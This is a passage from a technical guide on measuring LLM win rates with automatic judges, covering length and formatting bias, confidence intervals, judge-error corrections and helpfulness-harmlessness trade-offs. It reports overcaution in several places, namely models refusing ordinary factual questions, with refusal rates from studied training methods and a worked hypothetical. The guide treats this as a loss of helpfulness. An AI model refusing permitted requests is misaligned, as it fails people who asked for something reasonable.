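| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

Hu and colleagues criticize the length-controlled rate because it differs from people's verdicts by an average of 16 points. That comparison is harsh because people saw responses of different lengths, while the length-controlled rate estimates what would happen if the lengths were equal. A fairer comparison is with people's verdicts against the length-matched baseline, where the average gap is about 6 points. The gap is still 9.5 points for the third instruction, where the regression removed the model's whole advantage although people continued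 to prefer its responses at equal length.

The first two columns show that people penalized concise responses even more than GPT-4 did, and that the spread between the lowest and highest win rate was about the same for both (56 and 54 points). In this study, GPT-4's preference for longer responses was no stronger than people's. Removing that preference brings the result closer to a judgment of content at a fixed length, but further from what these people preferred.

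Hu and colleagues also used matched lengths to separate DPO's effect on length from its other effects. DPO made the responses of three Tülu 2 models 39% to 45% longer. It raised their win rates by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points against the usual baseline, and by 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points against the length-matched one, so 68% to 84% of the gain remained.

A weakness of matching is that it does not penalize a model for writing too much. In one of the study's examples, which asked whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 preferred a response of several hundred words to a much shorter one, while people preferred the short one. With a long baseline, GPT-4 and people preferred the same answer, but both answers were too long and neither was what the user needed.

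Matching also requires responses of the same length, and asking the model for a word count doesn't ensure this. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, asked four models to summarize 200 news articles in a tenth of the original length. Depending on the model, between 7% and 60% of first drafts came within 10% of the target. A program then counted the words and gave the model its count, the target and the difference, repeating this until the summary fit. Only 4 of 800 summaries missed the target after 100 attempts.

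Before this step, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. Afterwards it won 57%, and the average length difference between winner and loser fell from 13 or 14 words to about one, with the winner still longer. The number of rewrites had almost no correlation with the verdicts, so the procedure doesn't seem to have damaged the summaries. The study had no human labels, so it is unknown how many of the original 74% were mistakes. Once the lengths were close, position bias became the larger problem, so evaluators who match lengths still need to show each pair in both orders.

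### Formatting

Judges respond to layout as well as length. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write answers to 50 questions in two versions with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, with headings, bullet points and bold text. Five language models compared the versions in both orders and could declare a tie. Other pairs consisted of a response and a padded version of it (64 and 178 words on average), or a complete answer and a copy cut to about 40% of its length.

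Soumik reports net scores for the first two tests. The table converts them into win rates, so an unbiased judge would score 50% on both.

| Judge | Markdown over prose | Padded over original | Chose complete over cut answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 70% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 62% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% | 44% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70% | 72% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 48% | 96% |

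Four of the five judges strongly favoured markdown, while position moved the result by no more than 2 points on the same measure. But the position test used two identical responses, which a judge can easily recognize as a tie, so the small effect doesn't show that position bias has disappeared. Position has a much larger effect when the responses differ and the choice is difficult, as it did on LongJudgeBench.

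The preference for markdown was strongest on mathematics and factual questions and weakest on creative writing, where GPT-4o preferred prose. Headings and lists may help in a technical answer. To test this, two people compared 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while the four judges other than GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time on the same pairs. The two people agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, so they had no stable preference that the judges could have been matching. With 60 human verdicts, the margin of error is at least 12 points, so the gap between the human rate and the judge's rate is uncertain for the judge at 73% but not for the one at 97%.

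Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict reduced the preference for markdown from 88% to 80% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 84% to about 75% for Claude. Soumik recommends giving both responses the same formatting before judging. Removing the markdown from both is simple for short answers, but headings and tables help readers find things in a 7,000-word report, so it is better to convert both reports to one house style and keep their structure. Dubois and colleagues suggest adding other features to their regression, which could include the number of headings or bullet points. Reformatting will not remove unnecessary jargon, which *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) names as another feature that reward models can overvalue.

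### When length is part of the quality

When a user requests a long response, the length may be part of the request. Suppose a user asks for 6,000 words, the evaluated model writes 5,900, and the baseline writes 2,500. The length-controlled win rate estimates which model would win if both responses were equally long, so it does not penalize the baseline for falling far short of the requested length.

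Even when the user sets no length, the regression can't distinguish useful detail from padding. Suppose a model's reports match the baseline's in quality and length on half the prompts. On the other half, which concern medicines, the model adds a section on side effects that the baseline leaves out, and it wins 80% of those comparisons. Its raw win rate is 65%. Because it wins more only where it writes more, the regression attributes the whole advantage to length, and the length-controlled win rate is 50%. The lengths and verdicts would be the same if the added sections were padding and the judge favored padding. Telling the two cases apart requires reading the reports or testing whether they answer specific questions.

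The regression can also fail in the opposite direction. Suppose one model's reports average 3,000 words and the baseline's average 1,000, with a standard deviation of 400 words in the difference. A typical difference is then 5 standard deviations, and tanh is above 0.99 on nearly every prompt. Because the length term is nearly constant, the regression can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the model, and the penalty on φ assigns most of the advantage to the model. The "controlled" rate then stays close to the raw rate, even if length explains the entire advantage. AlpacaEval avoids this problem for most models because their responses are sometimes longer and sometimes shorter than the baseline's.

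AlpacaEval estimates the difficulty of each instruction from the results of more than 120 models. An evaluator who compares only two models on a new set of prompts has a single comparison per prompt, so they cannot estimate this and have to drop the difficulty term.

Length-matched pairs are easier to interpret but less representative. If the evaluator selects existing pairs of similar length, they may come mostly from prompts that both models answered briefly. Generating new responses to a fixed length avoids this selection, but tests the models under an instruction that users might never give. AdapAlpaca's 200-word ranges don't suit reports. A relative limit on the difference in length, such as 10% of the longer response, works at any length.

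### Which figures to report

1. If the task sets a length, give both models the same target and count the words. Report how often each model met it. Then compare the responses as written, and treat a clear miss as a failure of helpfulness.

2. Test the judge before using it. Take about 50 reports, make a padded copy of each that adds no information, and make another copy with important sections removed. A good judge prefers the original to both. Soumik's results suggest that many judges will pass the second test and fail the first.

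3. Report the raw win rate, the length-controlled win rate, both models' mean lengths, and the win rate on length-matched pairs with the number of such pairs. Report the raw win rate separately for prompts where the evaluated model wrote more and prompts where it wrote less. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) used a check of this kind on 600 pairs of reasoning texts averaging about 10,000 characters, and found that longer texts won in some cases and lost in others, depending on their quality. If the evaluated model is longer on almost every prompt, leave out the length-controlled rate and explain why.

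4. Choose the main figure according to the question.

| Question | Main figure |
|---|---|
| Which model's responses do users prefer as they are? | Raw win rate, from people or from a judge that passed the padding test |
| Did training improve the content or only add text? | Win rate on length-matched pairs |
| How do many chat models rank on short, general prompts? | Length-controlled win rate |
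| Which model follows a request for a set length better? | Raw win rate, with the share of responses that met the target |
| Which model's responses are less harmful? | Raw win rate |

Evaluators should measure harmlessness with the raw win rate, because a dangerous passage is just as dangerous if it appears only because the report is long. Adjusting for length could remove the penalty for writing it.

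5. If the figures disagree, read some of the pairs. Suppose a model has a raw win rate of 64%, a length-controlled rate of 51% and a rate of 52% on matched pairs, and its reports are half as long again as the baseline's. The advantage comes from the additional text, so the evaluator should have people mark what that text contributes in 30 or 40 reports. If it mostly answers questions the user would have asked next, the 64% is a fair result. If it mostly repeats earlier sections or gives general background, 52% is the better estimate of the model's advantage. If the matched rate were 60% instead, the regression would probably have removed real quality, as it did for GPT-4's detailed, relevant and logical responses.

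## Calculating the uncertainty and correcting for judge error

A win rate can be wrong because it comes from a sample of prompts, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different result. It can also be wrong because the judge makes mistakes, and adding prompts doesn't remove those mistakes. An ordinary confidence interval covers only the sampling error. Correcting for the judge's mistakes requires some human labels.

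### Sampling error

Suppose there are no ties, so each comparison scores 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If the true win rate is w, a single score has variance w(1 − w), and the mean of n independent scores has variance w(1 − w)/n. The standard error is the square root of that:

SE = √(w(1 − w) / n)

The evaluator substitutes the observed win rate for w. A 95% confidence interval then extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed rate. If many evaluators each drew their own sample of prompts and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

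| Observed win rate | Prompts | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 805 | 1.75 points | 51.6% to 58.4% |
| 55% | 300 | 2.87 points | 49.4% to 60.6% |

The result on 805 prompts is evidence that the model beats the baseline, but the same result on 300 prompts is not, because the interval then includes a win rate of 50%, which would mean no difference between the two. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many prompts.

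With ties counted as half a win, this formula gives an interval that is slightly too wide. The evaluator should instead divide the standard deviation of the actual scores (0, 0.5 and 1) by √n. For 104 wins, 30 ties and 66 losses, this reduces the margin from 6.8 points to 6.3.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the prompts in a test as a random sample from a much larger population of possible prompts. The confidence interval applies only to that population, so a narrow interval on everyday chat questions does not show how precisely the test measures performance on research reports.

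### Several responses to one prompt

The formula also assumes that the scores are independent, which is false if the evaluator collects several responses to each prompt. If a model that is weak on tax law answers the same tax question three times, it will probably lose all three comparisons, so the second and third add little information.

Suppose the chance of winning varies evenly from 0 to 100% across prompts, an example that Miller uses for test questions. The variance between prompts is then 1/12, and the average variance between responses to the same prompt is 1/6. With K responses to each of N prompts, the win rate has variance

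(1/12 + 1/(6K)) / N

For 200 prompts, the margin of error is 6.9 points with one response per prompt and 5.2 points with three. An evaluator who treated the 600 responses as independent comparisons would report 4.0 points, which in this example is the margin an unlimited number of responses per prompt would give.

Treating related questions as independent can greatly understate the standard error. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 points when treating the questions as independent and 1.34 points when accounting for the shared passages. The same correction raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points on MGSM, which repeats 250 mathematics problems in several languages.

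The simplest remedy is to average all the scores for a prompt, including those from swapped positions, and then use one score per prompt in the usual calculation. Another is the bootstrap, which estimates the uncertainty by resampling the data:

1. Draw as many prompts as the test contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep every response and verdict that belongs to each drawn prompt.
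3. Calculate the win rate.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and use the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Related prompts also need to stay together during resampling. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) asks each question in several paraphrases and resamples whole questions rather than single paraphrases. An evaluator who writes five prompts about the same contract should resample by contract. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average, but it is convenient for more complicated statistics such as a length-controlled win rate.

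Lowering the sampling temperature is a poor way to reduce the noise. It makes a model's responses to one prompt more alike but can make the results vary more between prompts. In one of Miller's examples, a temperature of 0 triples the variance between questions.

### Comparing two or more results

To compare two models that each have a win rate against the same anchor, the evaluator should subtract their scores prompt by prompt and calculate the standard error of the mean difference. Suppose the models score 55% and 60% on the same 805 prompts. The difference is 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 9.8 if the results are treated as unrelated. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5 because both models tend to win on the same prompts, the interval shrinks to between 1.6 and 8.4.

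An evaluation with many win rates will probably produce some false findings. If an evaluator measures helpfulness and harmlessness on three independent groups of prompts and the models are equal on all of them, there is a 26% chance that at least one of the six intervals will exclude 50%. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, adjusts for this across every comparison, so users can't adjust only the results that look interesting. It also calculates clustered standard errors and the number of prompts needed to detect a given difference.

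### How judge error changes a win rate

From here on, the true win rate θ is the share of prompts on which people prefer the evaluated model's response. Two numbers describe an automatic judge's errors when there are no ties:

- Sensitivity, q₁, is the probability that the judge prefers the evaluated model when people do.
- Specificity, q₀, is the probability that the judge prefers the baseline when people do.

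The judge reports a win in two situations. It recognises a real win, which happens on a share q₁θ of prompts, or it mistakes a loss for a win, which happens on a share (1 − q₀)(1 − θ). The expected observed rate is therefore

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Suppose a judge picks the response people prefer 60% of the time, whichever model wrote it, and the true win rate is 70%. The observed win rate is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 54%, which makes a large advantage look small. With this judge, a model that people always preferred would score only 60%.

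Suppose two models are evenly matched, and the judge recognises 80% of real wins but only 60% of real losses, counting the other 40% as wins. The observed win rate would be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 60%. On 805 prompts, the ordinary 95% confidence interval would run from 56.6% to 63.4%, wrongly suggesting that one model is better. Adding prompts would narrow the interval, but it would still centre on about 60% rather than the true 50%.

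Lopsided errors like these can arise when a judge favours longer responses and the evaluated model writes more than the baseline. Sensitivity and specificity therefore depend on both the judge and the pair of models being compared. Swapping the two models' roles would also swap these two values.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the equation for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

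θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The correction recovers the true rates in both examples: (0.54 + 0.6 − 1) / 0.2 is 70%, and (0.6 + 0.6 − 1) / 0.4 is 50%. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate q₀ and q₁ from a calibration set, a sample of pairs that both people and the judge have labelled.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, provide a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in those estimates. If people preferred the evaluated model in m₁ calibration pairs and the baseline in m₀, the standard error is approximately

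SE = √[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The terms under the square root come from the test prompts and the estimates of specificity and sensitivity. The full method also adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, which makes the interval more accurate for small samples.

The denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error. With 805 test prompts and 100 calibration pairs of each kind, the interval for the evenly matched models runs from 32% to 68%. For the judge that is right 60% of the time, the corrected rate of 70% has an almost useless interval of 30% to 100%.

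Human labels alone can give a more precise estimate. With 200 labels and a true rate of 50%, their margin of error is 6.9 points, compared with about 18 for the corrected rate. Lee and colleagues calculate that, for evenly matched models, the correction is worth using only if the judge is right more than about 85% of the time in both directions, even with unlimited judge verdicts. Otherwise, averaging the human labels and ignoring the judge gives a more precise result.

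### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. It adjusts the judge's average by its mean error on the human-labelled pairs:

PPI estimate = judge's win rate on the test pairs − (judge's win rate on the calibration pairs − people's win rate on the calibration pairs)

If the win rate on the calibration pairs is 61% according to the judge and 52% according to people, the judge overestimates it by 9 points. A judged win rate of 60% on the test pairs is then corrected to 51%.

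A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human result and uses the judge only as far as it helps:

PPI++ estimate = people's win rate on the calibration pairs + λ × (judge's win rate on the test pairs − judge's win rate on the calibration pairs)

The evaluator chooses λ to minimize the variance of the estimate. When λ is 1, the method is ordinary PPI. When the judge is no better than guessing, λ is close to 0 and the estimate is nearly the human result. With λ at 0.33, the example gives 52 + 0.33 × (60 − 61), or 51.7%.

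*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples unless the judge is perfect. It also proves that, for verdicts without ties, no standard estimator improves on a well-tuned PPI++. The next table compares the methods for evenly matched models, with 805 judged pairs and a separate 200 human-labelled pairs. It uses the paper's variance formulas for PPI and PPI++, and the standard errors given earlier for the other methods.

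| Method | Judge recognises 80% of wins, 60% of losses | Judge recognises 90% of both |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge verdicts | 60% ± 3.4 | 50% ± 3.5 |
| Human labels alone | 50% ± 6.9 | 50% ± 6.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 50% ± 17.7 | 50% ± 6.8 |
| PPI | 50% ± 8.2 | 50% ± 5.6 |
| PPI++ | 50% ± 6.5 | 50% ± 4.8 |

The raw rate from the better judge is correct only because the models are evenly matched, so the judge's errors cancel out. If the true rate were 70%, the raw rate would be 66%.

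With PPI++, the weaker judge's 805 verdicts improve precision about as much as 31 extra human labels would, and the better judge's verdicts are equivalent to about 210 labels. Mean accuracy on LongJudgeBench was 56%. If a judge were right that often in both directions, its 805 verdicts would be equivalent to about two labels. The 56% figure is only a rough guide because it counts failed judgments as errors, but a correction can't make a poor judge informative.

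PPI also handles ties more easily, because it works unchanged on scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, or on averages over two positions. The Rogan–Gladen method needs a table of how often the judge gives each verdict for each human verdict, and enough labelled examples to fill it.

### What happened on Chatbot Arena

Both research groups tested their methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena. Lee and colleagues estimated the win rates of six older models, including GPT-4 and Vicuna-13B, against randomly chosen opponents, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. In each of 100 random splits, they used 10% of the human votes as the calibration set and hid the rest. The correction reduced the average bias for all six models. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of the splits and were between 18 and 27 percentage points wide.

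They also checked how often the estimates put all six models in the right order, using three other judges.

| Judge | Share of votes used for calibration | Right order, raw | Right order, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

Correcting GPT-4.1's verdicts with the small calibration set made the ranking worse. The raw verdicts already ranked the models well, and the correction added more error from noise than it removed from bias.

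Chen, Lu and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B, using between 414 and 494 votes per pair. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 were the judges. They again used 10% of the votes for calibration, this time over 1,000 random splits. Their 90% intervals would be wider at the 95% level.

| Method | Mean width of 90% interval | How often it contained the true rate |
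|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 76 to 96 points | 100% |
| PPI | 35 to 44 points | Slightly more than 90% |
| PPI++ | 27 to 30 points | About 90% |

Raw verdicts did much worse. In three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the ordinary interval never contained the true rate.

The PPI++ intervals are about a third as wide as the Rogan–Gladen ones, but the judges seem to have added nothing useful in this experiment, since the 41 to 49 human votes in the calibration set would by themselves give an interval of roughly 24 to 26 points by the ordinary formula. This is plausible because J was only between 0.14 and 0.46. Lee and colleagues similarly found that none of the seven judges they examined on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for their correction to beat human labels alone, although GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, where the task is easier.

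### Which correction to use

The two groups favour different methods partly because they assume different calibration sets. The Rogan–Gladen correction requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity to be the same in the calibration set and the test set, but the true win rate can differ. PPI requires the judge's mean error to be the same in both sets, and this error usually changes when the true win rate does. Chen, Lu and colleagues avoid the problem by drawing the calibration pairs at random from the same data as the test set, and leave other cases to future work.

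Lee and colleagues showed the difference in a simulation. The judge recognised 90% of wins and 70% of losses, and the true win rate in the test was 50%. If the true win rate in the calibration set were 75%, the judge's errors there would cancel out, so PPI would leave the judge's estimate of 60% unchanged. PPI++ would be further off, at about 68%, because it relies more on the calibration set's own win rate. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 50%.

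This advantage matters when an evaluator has to reuse old labels, for instance from an earlier version of the model that won more often. But it depends on the judge's error rates staying the same when the models change, and they may not. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with two models' answers to multiple-choice questions with known answers. The judges marked each answer right or wrong instead of comparing pairs. In biology, Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's.

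| Estimate of Gemma's lead, in points | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++, separate calibration | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

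Both judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. With Mistral Large, J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Correcting both models' results with the same error rates gave a less accurate estimate than the raw result, and the whole interval favoured the wrong model. PPI++ identified the better model but overstated its lead. In mathematics, where the models were almost equal, the shared correction again favoured Qwen, even though the measured difference in J was small enough to be due to chance.

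The equivalent mistake in a win-rate test is to measure a judge's error rates on one pair of models and use them to correct the results for another. This is probably at least as risky, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity change with the relative length and style of the models' responses.

For most evaluations, the best design is to have people label a random subset of the test pairs and use PPI++. Random selection satisfies the main assumption of PPI++, that the labeled and unlabeled pairs come from the same distribution. The evaluator can then compare the result with the estimate from the human labels alone, and resample both the labeled and unlabeled sets by prompt to get a confidence interval. If new labels can't be collected, the Rogan–Gladen correction is the more defensible choice, provided there is some evidence that the judge's previously measured error rates apply to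 the test pairs.

### Calibrating on short responses

Short responses are much cheaper to label than long reports, but a correction calibrated on them can be wrong for reports if the judge's accuracy differs between the two. Suppose the true win rate is 70% on both, and the judge is right 85% of the time on short responses and 65% of the time on reports, regardless of which response is better. The judge's estimated win rate on the reports is then 56%. A Rogan–Gladen correction based on the short responses raises this to 59%, and PPI raises it to 62%. Neither method's interval would reveal the problem, because both are calculated on the assumption that the judge behaves the same way on short responses and reports.

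Lee and colleagues list response length among the factors that could violate their assumption. They suggest estimating separate error rates for short and long responses, correcting each group's result and then combining them. This still requires labels on long responses. Extrapolating from shorter ones is unsafe because judge accuracy falls with length on some kinds of document but not others, as Chen and colleagues found on LongJudgeBench.

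The calibration pairs should also match the test in subject, in the models being compared and in the quality being judged. A judge that correctly picks the more helpful report may still miss a dangerous passage, so helpfulness and harmlessness need separate corrections.

### Uncertainty from the choice of judge

An uncorrected win rate also depends on the choice of judge. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured this on 4,676 Chatbot Arena matches, using three judges and five wordings of the judging prompt to estimate the average result over all 15 combinations. Ordinary 95% intervals based on one judge and one wording worked reasonably well with 100 matches, but with 2,000 matches they contained that average only 78% of the time. More matches narrowed the intervals but did not reduce the difference between judges.

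The choice of judge usually affects scores more than the wording of the judge's prompt. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, differences between judges accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score, and prompt wording alone for less than 0.5%. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared ten reasoning models as judges of short texts and likewise found that the choice of model was the largest source of variation.

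Averaging over several judges reduces this variation. On the safety benchmark, Messing projected that three judges and three prompts would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the judges share, such as a preference for longer text. PPI deals with both problems if the calibration pairs are a random sample, because it corrects any judge's result towards the human one. The choice of judge then mainly affects the width of the interval.

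### Testing against a safety limit

A harmlessness test may ask whether a model's rate of harmful responses is below a fixed limit, instead of whether it beats a baseline. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, adapt the same error rates to this question. Let a be the limit, t the share of harmful responses that the judge catches and f the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. A model exactly at the limit would have a share a′ = f + (t − f)a of its responses flagged. To keep the risk of passing an unsafe model to about 5%, the judge must flag less than

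a′ − 1.645 √[a′(1 − a′)/n + a² t(1 − t)/m₁ + (1 − a)² f(1 − f)/m₀]

where n is the number of judged responses, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless responses in the calibration set.

Suppose the limit on harmful reports is 5%, and the judge catches 80% of harmful reports and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. A model at the limit would have 13.5% of its reports flagged on average. With 2,000 judged reports and a calibration set of 20 harmful and 380 harmless ones, a model passes only if less than 10.7% of its reports are flagged. A model that wrote harmful reports only 1% of the time would average right at that cutoff, so it would pass only about half the time. Most of the uncertainty comes from estimating how often the judge flags harmless reports, and labelling more harmless reports would reduce it.

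Feng and colleagues tested the method on data including SafeRLHF. They acknowledge that it is less likely than PPI to pass a safe model, but prefer it because it shows how the judge fails. An evaluator who learns that the judge raises too many false alarms, for example, knows what to fix.

### What to report

1. The number of prompts, the number of responses per prompt, and the wins, ties and losses.
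2. A 95% interval calculated by prompt, with a note of whether it includes uncertainty from the calibration set and the choice of judge.
3. The judge's exact model version and instructions.
4. The raw win rate, the corrected rate with the name of the method, and the rate from human labels alone.
5. The size of the calibration set, how the evaluator selected it, which models wrote the responses and how long they were.
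6. The judge's sensitivity and specificity with their intervals, separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.
7. Every comparison the evaluator made, including those that showed no difference.
8. A weaker claim if J is low or the corrected interval includes 50%. If the human labels alone give the narrower interval, use them for the main figure.

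## Reading helpfulness and harmlessness win rates together

Helpfulness and harmlessness need separate win rates because a model can gain on one by giving up some of the other. A model that refuses more requests usually writes less harmful text, but it also fails more people who asked for something reasonable. A single judgment of which response is better combines the gain with the loss, so the reader can't separate them.

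Suppose model A refuses every hostile request but also refuses 20% of ordinary ones. Model B answers every ordinary request but gives a harmful answer to 30% of hostile ones. On all other prompts, their responses are equally good, so the judge declares a tie.

| Test prompts | Model A's win rate over model B |
|---|---|
| Ordinary requests only | 40% |
| Hostile requests only | 65% |
| 100 ordinary and 100 hostile | 52.5% |
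| 150 ordinary and 50 hostile | 46.3% |

The combined rate puts A ahead with one mix of prompts and behind with another, although neither model has changed.

A verdict that combines helpfulness and harmlessness can also hide a loss in harmlessness on a single prompt. In the GPT-4 test by Wang and colleagues, each response got a single overall score from 1 to 10 that covered helpfulness, harmlessness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. Most of these are aspects of helpfulness, so a response could become somewhat more harmful and still score higher by adding depth and detail.

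### The Preference Vectors experiment

Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, kept the two qualities apart in both training and testing. They trained four copies of a model with DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF, which labels each pair for both qualities. One copy learned to prefer the more helpful response. Another learned from the same pairs with the labels swapped, so it came to prefer the less helpful one. The other two copies did the same for harmlessness. The researchers then combined the copies:

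θ(new) = θ(base) + η₁ [θ(helpful) − θ(unhelpful)] + η₂ [θ(harmless) − θ(harmful)]

θ is the full set of a model's weights, and each difference in brackets is a "preference vector". The numbers η₁ and η₂ set the strength of each quality, and a developer can change them without retraining. Both were 1 in the main tests.

The human evaluation compared this method with three others. Reward Soup trains one model for each quality with reinforcement learning and averages their weights. Safe-RLHF maximizes a helpfulness reward while keeping a harm score below a limit. BFPO puts both qualities into a single DPO-style objective. For each quality, students with machine learning research experience ranked the four methods' responses to 50 questions from best to worst, without knowing which method produced which. A response's score was the share of the other three that it beat, so second place counted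 as two thirds of a win.

In a separate test of refusals, the researchers put 817 ordinary factual questions to 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. GPT-4o rated each answer from 0 (no refusal) to 1 (complete refusal).

| Method | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate | Average of the two | Refusal of ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference Vectors | 77.5% | 52.2% | 64.9% | 10.1% |
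| Reward Soup | 38.4% | 58.6% | 48.5% | 18.9% |
| Safe-RLHF | 31.8% | 55.0% | 43.4% | 21.2% |
| BFPO | 52.3% | 34.1% | 43.2% | 6.5% |

Safe-RLHF and BFPO have almost the same average, but people found Safe-RLHF much more harmless and BFPO much more helpful. Safe-RLHF also refused ordinary questions about three times as often as BFPO.

The two methods that refused most had the highest harmlessness win rates and the lowest helpfulness win rates. The refusals probably caused the low helpfulness win rates, but the refusal test can't prove this because it used different questions from the rankings. The pattern was more extreme on Mistral 7B, another small model. GPT-4o gave its Safe-RLHF version 8.5 out of 10 for harmlessness and 3.4 for helpfulness, compared with 5.9 and 4.7 for the BFPO version.

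The harmlessness win rates are less informative than they look. With 50 questions, the margin of error on the difference between two methods is roughly 17 points, so only BFPO clearly differs from the others. Participants also had to rank all four responses, even if several were equally safe. In the sample question, which asks how to break into a neighbor's Wi-Fi, three of the four responses refuse, so participants had to order those three by something else, such as tone. The instructions also defined a harmless response partly as one that provides "clear and respectful information", so the harmlessness ranking partly reflects helpfulness.

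### Plotting methods on both axes

The trade-off is easier to see on a plot with the helpfulness win rate on the horizontal axis and the harmlessness win rate on the vertical axis. If every method is compared with the same baseline on the same prompts, the baseline sits at 50% on both axes. A method above and to the right of the baseline is both more helpful and more harmless. A method above and to the left is more harmless but less helpful, often because it refuses more prompts.

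One method is clearly better than another only if it scores higher on helpfulness or harmlessness and no lower on the other. In the human evaluation, Preference Vectors beat BFPO on both. Reward Soup was slightly ahead of Safe-RLHF on both, although chance could explain the gap. Reward Soup scored 6.4 points higher than Preference Vectors on harmlessness but 39.1 points lower on helpfulness, so it is the better choice only for a developer who values one point of harmlessness more than about six points of helpfulness.

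These points come from ranking four methods against each other, so adding a fifth would move all of them. Comparing each method with a fixed baseline avoids this. Each point also needs confidence intervals for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

A method with adjustable weights traces a curve on the plot instead of occupying a single point. Huang, Sengupta and colleagues (2024), in *DeAL*, published enough results to draw one. DeAL steers a model while it writes. At each step it takes the most likely next tokens, has the model write a short continuation from each, and chooses the token with the highest value of

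log P(text so far) + λ × reward(text so far and continuation)

where P is the model's own probability and λ sets the influence of the reward. The researchers trained three small reward models on HH-RLHF: one on the helpfulness half, one on the harmlessness half and one on everything. They used these rewards to steer MPT-7B-instruct, a 2023 model, and asked people whether each response was helpful or harmless. The results are therefore absolute shares of responses, not win rates. HarmfulQ is a separate set of malicious questions.

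| Reward used | Helpful, HH-RLHF | Harmless, HH-RLHF | Harmless, HarmfulQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 40% | 43% |
| Helpfulness only | 77% | 37% | 20% |
| Mostly helpfulness | 67% | 40% | 43% |
| Equal weights | 48% | 57% | 77% |
| Three quarters harmlessness | 34% | 57% | 100% |
| Harmlessness only | 23% | 57% | 100% |
| Joint reward model | 67% | 67% | 100% |

Raising the weight on harmlessness from three quarters to the maximum did not improve results on either harmlessness test and lowered helpfulness by 11 points. The right weight also varied with the subject. The model stopped explaining how to buy stolen goods when harmlessness had half the weight, but a harmless answer to a question about neo-Nazism required at least three quarters.

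The joint reward model did better than any of the mixtures. It was as helpful as the mostly helpful mixture, but 67% of its responses on HH-RLHF were harmless, compared with 40% for the mixture. The sample was probably small, since most of the shares are multiples of one thirtieth, and with 30 responses a 27-point gap is only just larger than chance would explain. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that separate rewards always train a better model. They do let a user choose the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, while the joint model's balance depends on its training data. Both approaches still require separate tests of helpfulness and harmlessness.

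### What a relative harmlessness score leaves out

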